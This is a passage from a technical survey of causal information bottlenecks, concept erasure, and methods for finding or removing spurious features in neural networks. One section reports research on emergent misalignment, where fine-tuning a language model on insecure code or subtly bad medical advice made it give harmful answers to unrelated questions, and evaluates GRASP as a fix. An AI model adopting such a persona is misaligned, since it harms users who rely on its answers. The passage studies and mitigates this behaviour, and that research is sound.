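An ordinary information bottleneck favors inputs that predict the label, whether or not they cause it. In the sheep example, it can keep the 0.10 bits that the query shares with the target's position, although changing the query would not move the target. One remedy is to measure how the label responds when someone intervenes to set the input.

### Causal entropy and causal information gain

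Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, study two quantities they had introduced a year earlier. Causal entropy is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after an experimenter sets X to a known value:

H_c(Y | do(X)) = Σ_x p*(x) H(Y | do(X = x))

The weights p*(x) are the experimenter's choice, and need not match how often each x occurs in the data. Causal information gain is the resulting fall in uncertainty:

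I_c(Y | do(X)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y | do(X))

In the sheep example, the target is central 60% of the time, both overall and under do(sheep) or do(no sheep). The entropy of its position is therefore 0.971 bits in every case, and the gain is zero. Simoes and colleagues note that the gain is zero for any weights whenever X has no total effect on Y. Setting the photo type does reduce the entropy, to 0.469 bits for posed photographs and 0.881 bits for candid ones, so with equal weights the gain is about 0.30 bits.

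Causal information gain can be negative, unlike mutual information. Suppose half of all days are cold and a thermostat runs the heating on exactly those days, so the room is always comfortable and H(Y) is zero. If someone fixes the heating on or off regardless of the weather, the room is comfortable on only half the days. The causal entropy is then one bit and the gain is −1. The gain can still be used to compare representations, because H(Y) is the same for all of them and only the causal entropy differs.

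### Intervening on a compressed variable

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, put this gain in place of the bottleneck's prediction term. The aim is to minimise

I(X; T) − β I_c(Y | do(T))

The representation T should hold little information about X while keeping control over Y, with β setting the trade-off between the two. Temperature is an example of such a summary. Someone can change the pressure on the walls of a room by changing the temperature, without choosing a velocity for each of some 10²³ particles.

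T is computed from X, so nobody can set it directly. Setting T to t has to mean setting X to one of the values that T represents as t, and the user must decide how often to choose each of them. Simoes and colleagues start from a prior p*(x) over settings of X, usually uniform, and apply Bayes' rule to the encoder q(t | x):

p*(x | t) = q(t | x) p*(x) / Σ_x′ q(t | x′) p*(x′)

The effect of setting T is the average effect of these settings of X:

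P(y | do(T = t)) = Σ_x p*(x | t) P(y | do(X = x))

The prior affects this average only when the values of x in a group have different effects on Y. Setting a real temperature might mean different things depending on the kind of radiator, but T is an artificial summary, so its designer may define what setting T means.

The remaining ingredient is P(y | do(X = x)). When observed variables Z satisfy the back-door condition for X and Y, the formula becomes

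P(y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_x P(y | x, z) p*(x | t)

A user therefore needs to know and have measured a valid adjustment set, but does not need the rest of the causal graph. Experiments, or another identification formula, could supply P(y | do(X = x)) instead. In the sheep example, nobody would have to identify the word "sheep" as spurious, but someone would have to identify the type of photograph as the confounder and record it for every photograph. The gain would then be zero for every T, and a constant representation, which removes the word, would be best whatever the value of β.

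### The confounded addition problem

Simoes and colleagues test the method on a small problem where the right answer is known. X consists of two yes-or-no variables, X₁ and X₂, and a variable W, equal to 0 or 3, affects both X₁ and Y:

Y = W + (X₁ + X₂) × N

N is a coin flip, 0 or 1. X₂ and W are also decided by coin flips. X₁ is another coin flip, except that it always equals 1 when W = 3 and X₂ = 1.

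X affects Y only through the sum X₁ + X₂, so a representation with three possible values should give (0,1) and (1,0) the same value. The averages below follow from the equations, and the last two columns show the groups that Simoes and colleagues report.

| X₁, X₂ | Average Y when observed | Average Y when set | Causal bottleneck | Ordinary bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | A | A |
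| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | B | A |
| 1, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | B | B |
| 1, 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | C | C |

Observing (0,1) reveals that W is 0, which makes a low Y likely. Setting X to (0,1) does not change W, so it has the same effect on Y as setting X to (1,0). With equal weights on the four settings, the causal grouping gives 0.55 bits of control over Y and the ordinary grouping gives 0.39.

However, the published equations do not fully support the comparison. They imply that the causal grouping also predicts Y better, with 0.61 bits of mutual information compared with 0.53 for the grouping reported for the ordinary bottleneck. An ordinary bottleneck limited to three values should therefore have found the sum too. Its search may have stopped at a local optimum, or the program may have used slightly different equations. But with four values, an ordinary bottleneck would separate (0,1) from (1,0), because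 doing so adds 0.09 bits about Y, while the causal version would gain no control from separating them.

Positivity also fails, because (0,1) never occurs when W = 3. The correct result must therefore depend partly on how the program fills in this missing case.

### Mutations in mice, and what the success rates measure

A problem about mouse genetics avoids the positivity failure. Four yes-or-no variables record mutations, Y is body mass, and the strain of mouse, S, affects Y and the last two mutations:

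Y = S + X₁ + X₂ + (2 − X₃) X₁X₂ + noise

The first two mutations each add one unit of mass alone, but together they add four. The third mutation reduces that combined effect to three units and otherwise does nothing, and the fourth has no effect at all. The causal bottleneck found the four resulting levels of effect, which are zero, one, three and four units. The ordinary bottleneck grouped together mice with both of the first two mutations, whether or not they had the protective third one, and it used the fourth mutation to divide mice that had neither of the first two.

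Confounding partly explains why that division was attractive, since the third and fourth mutations indicate the strain. Frequency also matters. Only 9% of the simulated mice carry both of the first two mutations, so an ordinary bottleneck loses little information by grouping these double mutants with other mice. The causal version weights all 16 combinations equally, which raises the share of double mutants to 25%.

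The remaining problem has no confounder: Y depends on whether X is odd or even, and the ordinary and causal bottlenecks agree. Simoes and colleagues report that the causal bottleneck found the correct grouping in 100% of runs on this problem, 98% on confounded addition and 95% on the mutations.

All three problems are small and use only discrete variables, and these success rates come from runs that gave the compression term no weight. The program was forced to compress by the number of values allowed for T, which the researchers set to two, three and four to match the correct answers. In runs that weighted compression, they checked only that total compression removed all information about X and that giving control more weight never reduced control. The tests are therefore good evidence that the program can maximise control, but weak evidence about how it would choose the size of a representation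 when the correct size is unknown.

### Control and prediction

A representation that gives control over the label may be useless for predicting it. In the X-ray example, pneumonia causes the cloudy patch, and editing the image would not change whether the patient has pneumonia. The causal information gain is therefore zero, and the best causal representation is a constant. This constant discards the hospital token, as intended, but it also discards the patch, which is useful for predicting pneumonia.

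The result changes if Y is the diagnosis a radiologist writes down after looking at the image, because the image does affect that diagnosis. The causal information bottleneck is useful for choosing what to change, such as which genes to edit. For prediction, it makes sense only when the input causes the label, and even then it can lose accuracy that a stable confounder would have provided.

### CaMIB: a bottleneck and a learned mask

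Several larger models combine the words "causal" and "bottleneck", but their objectives differ. CaMIB, the model in *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*, detects sentiment, humour and sarcasm in speech, video and text. It applies an ordinary variational bottleneck to each type of input separately, with no interventional term.

The paper's causal terms describe the later stages of the method. A small network gives every element of the combined representation a number c between 0 and 1. Multiplying the element by c gives its "causal" part, and multiplying it by 1 − c gives its "shortcut" part. Training rewards correct predictions from the causal part and uninformative ones from the shortcut part. It also adds shortcut parts from other examples to each causal part and rewards predicting the same label, a step the paper calls back-door adjustment.

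This recombination intervenes on the network's features, not on anything in the world. It trains the model to ignore whatever the mask has put in the shortcut part, but the objective does not ensure that spurious features end up there. A shortcut that predicts the label in training improves the causal part's predictions and violates the constraint on the shortcut part, so the loss is lower when the shortcut is in the causal part.

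The paper also pulls the causal part towards what it calls an instrumental variable, the output of an attention layer over the same features. A genuine instrument must be unrelated to the confounders, but this output is computed from the features and so inherits any confounding they contain.

CaMIB nevertheless outperformed ITHP, an ordinary bottleneck method with the same language encoder. On the sentiment data set CMU-MOSI, CaMIB told positive from negative clips with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for ITHP. On a version of the data with a shifted test set, CaMIB scored 84.4%, the next-best method 83.3%, and ITHP 81.2%. CaMIB's lead over ITHP doubled under the shift, which is better evidence of reduced shortcut use than its lead on the original data.

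The source of that improvement is unclear, because the main ablations used the original data. On that data, CaMIB without its bottleneck still beat a method built on the bottleneck alone. Removing the pull towards the attention output reduced performance more than most other changes, so some of the benefit may come from combining the types of input more effectively.

### Restricting the inputs to a Markov blanket

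Javidian's causally aware bottleneck uses causal structure to choose the encoder's inputs. The encoder receives only the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, no other variable in the graph adds information about the target. The objective is again the ordinary bottleneck objective, with no interventional term.

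Including effects makes the method suitable for prediction. A bottleneck restricted in this way would keep the cloudy patch in the X-ray example. The guarantee holds only if the relation between the target and its blanket stays the same in the new data, and the user must know the blanket or estimate it reliably.

Javidian tested the method on a simulated network of 64 genetic and plant-trait variables, after changing the distributions of three of them. The linear version had an R² of 0.57 on the hidden trait, compared with 0.12 for a neural version of the same bottleneck, −0.10 for a Bayesian network fitted to the original data and −1.77 for a plain neural network.

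A test on real immune cells gave mixed results. Javidian trained on 853 cells stimulated in one way and predicted the activity of ten signalling molecules in 913 cells stimulated in another. For the protein Erk, the linear bottleneck had an R² of 0.92 and the Bayesian network 0.30. The two methods scored almost the same on five of the ten molecules. For Jnk, every method did worse than predicting the average, perhaps because the new stimulus changed the mechanism.

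These comparisons do not include an ordinary regression on the same blanket variables. The linear bottleneck closely resembles such a regression here, so the gains probably come from choosing the inputs rather than compressing them.

### Structural causal bottleneck models

*Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* (Bing, Wahl and Runge, 2026) builds compression into the causal graph. Each variable may be a long vector, such as a map of ocean temperatures, but it affects another variable only through a short summary. For example, rainfall in West Africa might depend on the Pacific only through the current phase of El Niño. The summary of a cause can differ from one effect to another. In one simulation, a point in the plane affects one variable through its distance from the origin and another through the quadrant it lies in.

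Their information-bottleneck version, which uses one summary T for all the effects of X, minimises

I(X; T | P) − β I(C; T | P)

Here C is the set of variables that X directly causes, and P is the set of summaries of X's direct causes. The formula contains no do-operator, but conditioning on P closes the back-door paths if the graph is right. In the sheep example, this corresponds to measuring information within each photo type, where the query and the position share no information. The causal reading is therefore justified, but the user must supply the full graph for the variables involved.

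Bing and colleagues fit regressions with a narrow middle layer. They prove that if the noise is additive and each summary contains no unnecessary information, the observed data determine each summary up to a relabelling of its values. In linear simulations with ten variables, recovery stopped improving at about 10,000 samples. Recovery was less accurate in the nonlinear case. Making the middle layer wider than necessary did no harm, but making it too narrow lost information.

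The same framework shows which information about a confounder to keep when estimating an effect. Suppose a confounder has three independent parts, A, B and D, each with variance 1. The treatment is A + B plus noise, and the outcome is the treatment's effect plus B + D plus noise, where both noise terms also have variance 1. Adjusting for any of the following gives the right effect in a large sample, but with different precision:

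| Adjust for | Relative variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| B + D, the summary that affects the outcome | 0.4 |
| A, B and D separately | 1.0 |
| A + B, the summary that affects the treatment | 2.5 |

Bing and colleagues prove this ordering for linear models. Dropping A helps because it leaves more variation in the treatment that is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Their theory assumes that the true summaries are known, and the advantage disappears if the mechanisms depart even slightly from the assumed low-dimensional form. A summary that omits part of what affects the outcome can also leave some confounding in place. If the treatment and the outcome share an unobserved confounder, observational data alone are not enough to learn the treatment's summary, so the researchers suggest using a small randomised trial.

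### What compression adds to causal knowledge

Minimising information does not show which features are causes. The methods with a sound causal interpretation are given that knowledge beforehand, as an adjustment set, a Markov blanket or a graph. Once P(Y | do(X = x)) is known for every x, a user who wants full control can simply group the values of X that have identical effects on Y. Simoes and colleagues prove that this grouping, which Chalupka and colleagues proposed earlier, maximises causal information gain if T has enough values.

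The information objective matters when T has too few values to separate all the effects, or when each bit is penalized. The objective then determines which differences are lost, and the result may not suit the user. If T can take only two values in the addition problem, the grouping with the most control merges the sums 0 and 2 and keeps 1 separate. This merges the settings with the lowest and highest average Y, because entropy does not depend on how far apart the values of Y are.

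## Erasing a concept from a trained model's representation

Concept erasure edits a trained network's representation so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from it, whereas penalties and bottlenecks shape the representation during training. The edit requires examples labelled with the attribute, but usually no retraining.

Most methods are linear. A linear classifier predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and its weights define a direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains such a classifier, removes every representation's component along that direction, and repeats until no new classifier predicts the attribute better than always guessing its most common value.

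INLP can remove much more than the target concept. The classifier it trains to predict the concept also gives weight to features that merely correlate with the concept, so projecting out the classifier's direction damages those features too. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that a classifier gave weight to other features even when they made conditions as favourable as they could for learning only the concept's own.

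### The smallest linear edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a formula that erases a concept in one step. Let X be the representation and Z the attribute. They prove that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess exactly when

Cov(X, Z) = 0

For a yes-or-no attribute, this means that the average representation is the same in both groups, so any score computed as a weighted sum of the representation's numbers also has the same average in both. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing the scores within a group by their average never raises the expected loss. Because both groups have the same average, a constant score can predict the attribute at least as well as any such weighted sum.

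Many edits meet this condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest average squared change. Let c be the vector of covariances between X and Z, Σ the covariance matrix of X, and μ its mean. For a yes-or-no attribute and an invertible Σ, the edit is

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The ratio is a rescaled linear estimate of Z, which the edit subtracts along c.

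In an example adapted from Belrose and colleagues, a representation has two numbers, X₁ and X₂. X₁ is the animal's shape, with 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. X₂ is X₁ + Z, where Z is the background, with 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The four combinations of shape and background are equally common, so Z is independent of X₁.

| Shape | Background | (X₁, X₂) | After setting X₂ to 0 | After LEACE |
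|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | grass | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Cow | sand | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Camel | grass | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Camel | sand | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Only X₂ has a non-zero covariance with the background, so c = (0, 1). An ordinary perpendicular projection sets X₂ to zero, for an average squared change of 2. In the LEACE formula, the ratio equals X₂ − X₁, which is Z. Subtracting it from X₂ leaves X₁, for an average squared change of 1. Both edits remove the background completely, but LEACE keeps the part of X₂ that came from the shape.

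Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used the edited representations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier correctly labels women and men in the same profession, and this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The edit had removed the linear difference between women and men overall, but not within each profession.

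### Erasure as a test of what a model uses

Researchers often train a classifier, called a probe, to find out what information a representation contains. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. If the next layer gives zero weight to one of the numbers in the representation, a probe can still read that number, but changing it has no effect on the output.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They used INLP to erase six grammatical or naming properties from BERT's final representations, then measured how often BERT predicted the right word. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time because the words were visible in its input.

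| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

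The probe found the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time, yet erasing this information did not reduce word accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for random removal, so the model seems to use them slightly in that setting.

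The coarse part-of-speech result is good evidence that BERT uses this information, because removing dimensions at random did little damage. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy for every property except grammatical relations, which suggests that the erasure had removed other information too.

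The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about how much a model relies on a concept. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on each layer of BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11. They also erased part of speech at every layer of larger language models. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while a method using perpendicular projections raised it to 3.16. Random removal had no effect. An experiment using only the perpendicular projections would have overstated how much the model relies on part of speech.

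### CausaLM and the need for a control concept

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, remove a concept through further training instead of projection. They start from a causal graph of the concepts that produce a text, and choose one concept to forget and a possible confounder to keep. They then continue BERT's usual training with two extra classifiers, rewarding BERT when the first can predict the confounder from its representation and penalising it when the second can predict the chosen concept. To estimate the concept's effect, they train one classifier on the original representation and another on the new one, and take the difference between their predictions.

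Feder and colleagues checked these estimates on template sentences about people's moods, where changing a name and its pronouns creates a true counterfactual. The table shows the average change in the predicted probabilities, summed over the possible moods. In the "correlated" data, the person's gender or race correlated with the mood.

| Concept | Training data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
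| Gender | balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | correlated | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | correlated | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

INLP overestimated every effect, possibly because it did not protect the other concept. Simply comparing the predictions for men and women gave 0.057 in the correlated gender data, far below the true effect of 0.210.

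CausaLM came much closer, but it measures the effect of removing a concept, which differs slightly from the effect of changing it. If a classifier gives "joy" a probability of 0.6 with a man's name, 0.4 with a woman's and 0.5 with no gender information, swapping the name changes the probability by 0.2 and removing gender information changes it by 0.1. CausaLM also compares two separately trained classifiers, so some of the difference it measures may come from retraining. Where approximate counterfactual texts are available, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) recommends using them to train a second model that imitates how the first would respond to the change.

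### When the concept is correlated with the task

Erasure becomes much harder when the attribute predicts the label. Suppose a representation in the X-ray example consists of two numbers, D for the diagnosis (1 for pneumonia, 0 otherwise) and H for the hospital (1 for A, 0 for B). The average of D is the share of patients with pneumonia, which is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. A linear classifier can therefore use D to predict the hospital, and preventing that requires changing D as well as H.

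LEACE makes H constant and replaces D with D − 0.6H + 0.3. This new value averages 0.5 at both hospitals. But patients with pneumonia score 0.7 at A and 1.3 at B, while the others score −0.3 at A and 0.3 at B. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can now work out the hospital from this value, which was impossible before the edit.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. If a binary task label and a binary attribute are associated, any edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task class also removes all linear information about the task. This is the linear counterpart of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. The result also explains why the gender gap within professions returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier.

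He and colleagues tested erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Their version of LEACE removes only the directions that correlate with the tube among images with the same diagnosis. The table gives the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

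| Test | Original | LEACE | Within-diagnosis LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Collapsed lung, linear, images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE reduced performance on images without tubes from 0.886 to 0.808. Removing the shortcut should not hurt performance on these images, because a classifier that relies on tubes will tend to miss untreated patients. The within-diagnosis version did less damage and hid the tube about equally well, but it requires diagnosis and tube labels for the images used to fit it. On pairs of facial attributes, most of them only weakly associated, this version's advantage appeared mainly where the association was strong.

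Both versions left the tube easy to detect because linear erasure does not remove non-linear traces. If a feature is 2 or −2 on grass and 1 or −1 on sand, its average is zero on both, but its square is 4 on grass and 1 on sand. On the facial attributes, a linear classifier scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new images after LEACE, while a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. A network with further non-linear layers could therefore still use a concept after linear erasure, so an unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores the concept.

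Erasure also differs from adjusting for a confounder. Suppose a representation in the sheep example records only whether the query mentions sheep. This is correlated with photo type, so erasing photo type with LEACE turns the representation into a constant. The best prediction is then 0.60 for every query, which matches the back-door result only because the query has no effect on position. If the query did have an effect, erasure would remove it, while back-door adjustment would preserve it. Intervening on activations shows which features the network depends on, but deciding whether it should depend on them still requires the data's causal graph.

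### Ablating sparse autoencoder features

Linear erasure needs examples in which the concept and the task vary separately. The ambiguous set, a version of the biographies data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, has no such examples. Its gender and profession labels are identical, so erasing gender also erases profession.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method that relies on human judgement to choose which features to remove. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as female pronouns. SHIFT finds the features that most affect a profession classifier, a person decides which are irrelevant to predicting profession, and the method switches those off. Researchers then test the classifier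 on a balanced set, where gender and profession are independent.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SHIFT reached 88.5% accuracy on profession and 76.0% in the worst group. The classifier's answers matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the ideal 50%. Most of the improvement came from switching off features. Autoencoders specialised for this kind of text raised worst-group accuracy by a further 12.5%, partly because they captured information that the general autoencoder left in its reconstruction error. A person reviewing features can't remove a concept that the autoencoder doesn't represent.

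*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the search for relevant features with a sparse linear classifier. On three language models, this method matched SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time. These tests all used the same biographies task, where the unwanted concept is easy to name and recognise. A reviewer would find it harder to judge a feature whose relevance to the task is uncertain.

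### Removing a correlation during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can introduce a spurious correlation that nobody thought to look for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when they presented the same code as educational material.

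*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a confounder, the data creator's intent, which determines both the task T (insecure code) and a persona S (a malicious programmer). Every training example contains both, so positivity fails and the examples alone can't show which the model should learn. The paper's method, GRASP, tries to separate them using the changes fine-tuning makes to the model's weights.

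The theory treats the total change to a weight matrix, ΔW, as proportional to the sum of the gradients from N examples, and splits each gradient into a persona part and a task part. It then makes three assumptions:

- The persona part has the same form in every example, α_i u_S v_Sᵀ. It responds to one input direction v_S and writes to one output direction u_S, and only its strength α_i varies.
- The average task gradient μ_T is spread about evenly over r_T directions, because a complex task has many parts. The remaining task variation is random, with a size of at most τ.
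- The persona is much stronger than the task on average, because the pre-trained model did not expect the two to occur together.

Let u₁ and v₁ be the strongest output and input directions in ΔW, which a standard matrix calculation (singular value decomposition) supplies. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ / (ᾱ√N))

where ᾱ is the persona's average strength. A value of 1 means perfect recovery. If the task is a tenth as strong as the persona and spread over 25 directions, the bound is 0.96 for a large data set.

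The method relies most on the third assumption. A gap between the strongest direction and the rest shows that one direction dominates, but not that it is spurious. It could be a coherent part of the task, such as a required format. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that their bound then guarantees nothing, but the algorithm would still return a direction and remove it. They suggest inspecting the direction and using subject knowledge to decide whether it is spurious, which brings back some of the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

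GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally and records u₁ and v₁ for each weight matrix. It then discards that training, starts again from the original model and changes each gradient g to

g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. In coordinates where u₁ and v₁ are the first axes, the method freezes the top-left entry of the weight matrix and lets the others change. The model keeps the use it made of that connection before fine-tuning but can't strengthen it. In this sense the method removes the new correlation and leaves the underlying factor alone. Erasing a direction from the activations would remove old and new uses together. The guarantee is limited because the model could still learn to write to the same output direction in response to other inputs.

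The first experiment fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on insecure code and collected 800 answers to general questions. "Activation ablation" uses labels or human judgement to choose directions, then removes them from the activations during fine-tuning.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
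| Activation ablation, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Activation ablation, autoencoder features | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so GRASP learned nearly all of the task. With zero cases in 800 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which is far below the rate for ordinary fine-tuning. Blocking the strongest direction did little harm to performance on the task, which also supports the assumption that this direction did not represent the task.

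In the second experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to give subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the intended style on medical questions, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Activation ablation during training reduced misalignment less, to 1.3%, but raised the style score to 2.85. Removing the direction only when the model was answering reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 questions.

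The third experiment used 3,407 human-written financial posts from Reddit, 70% of which leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. GRASP reduced this to 0.397, removing 55% of the shift. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. But it had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so both methods made the advice worse, and the experiment can't show that GRASP preserves a skill that fine-tuning teaches. None of the three experiments measured whether the model can still use the persona when a user has a legitimate reason to ask for it, which would be the most direct test of the claim that the underlying factor survives.

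## Telling spurious from causal features without environment labels

GRASP, the fine-tuning method in the previous section, removes whichever direction dominates the change in the weights, even if that direction is relevant to the task. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs a record of which environment each example came from, but many data sets contain only inputs and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can, in general, identify spurious features from such data alone.

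### Two processes behind one data set

Their example has two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, a yes-or-no label Y, and two environments of equal size. Either of these processes could have produced the data:

- X₁ causes Y, and the two match 75% of the time in both environments. Y causes X₂, which matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X₂ causes Y, and the two match 85% of the time in both environments. Y causes X₁, which matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

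Pooling the environments leaves only the average of the two shifting rates, which is 85% for X₂ in the first process and 75% for X₁ in the second. In both processes, whether one feature matches the label is independent of whether the other does, so the shares multiply:

| Features that match the label | First process | Second process | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 63.75% |
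| X₁ only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 11.25% |
| X₂ only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 21.25% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 3.75% |

Each label also occurs half the time in both processes, so the pooled distributions are identical and more data of the same kind would not help. With environment labels, a learner can easily identify the cause as the feature whose match rate stays constant. Without them, it must rely on X₁, X₂ or both, and each choice will fail under at least one of the processes when the shifting rate changes again.

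The general theorem covers labels of the form Y = g(X_v, noise), where X_v are the direct causes and the noise is independent of them. The input may be any reversible mixture of X_v and the spurious features X_s. For every such data set with a spurious feature, another process produces the same distribution of inputs and labels, but in that process one of the spurious features is a cause of the label.

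The proof for a single cause uses the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order:

P(x_v, x_s, y) = P(x_s) P(y | x_s) P(x_v | y, x_s)

We can therefore draw X_s first, generate the label from X_s and a random number, and draw X_v last. This process reproduces the data with the roles of X_s and X_v reversed. If there are several causes, reversing the role of one is enough.

The theorem allows the equations to take any form, so an assumption about their form might make it possible to distinguish causal features from spurious ones. It also assumes that the learner has no timestamps, experiments or knowledge of what the features mean. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a related problem for programs that choose which examples people should label. These programs have to choose from the inputs alone, which don't show whether a feature is invariant or spurious.

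### Inferring the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to reconstruct the missing environments. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier as a reference model.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups so that the reference model violates IRM's invariance condition as strongly as possible.
3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new model on them, either with IRM or with group DRO, which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest.

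Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only a spurious feature, the most extreme division separates the examples where that feature matches the label from the rest. If the reference model in the example above uses X₂, then X₂ matches the label in all of one group and none of the other, so an invariant learner has to drop it. X₁ matches the label 75% of the time in both groups (63.75/85 and 11.25/15), so the learner keeps it.

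But a reference model that uses X₁ gives the opposite result. X₂ then matches the label 85% of the time in both groups, and the learner drops X₁. Which feature the learner drops therefore depends entirely on what the reference model learned. Under either process, ordinary training favours X₂ because X₂ matches the label more often, so EIIL should succeed under the first process and fail under the second.

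Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. In Coloured MNIST, the digit's shape is the cause and colour is the shifting effect. They also built MCOLOR, which swaps these roles. In both test sets, the shifting feature matches the label only 10% of the time. Learning from Failure, in the last row, is another method that works without environment labels.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
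|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the cause alone | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |

EIIL slightly outperforms IRM when shape is the cause, but it keeps the wrong feature when colour is the cause. IRM does well in both cases because it has the true environments.

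Creager and colleagues had already found this weakness by varying the share of wrong labels in Coloured MNIST. When noise changed more than 20% of the labels, ordinary training learned colour and EIIL did at least as well as IRM, but when it changed fewer than 10%, ordinary training learned shape and EIIL failed. A hand-written colour classifier worked well as the reference model at every noise level, but writing one requires knowing that colour is spurious.

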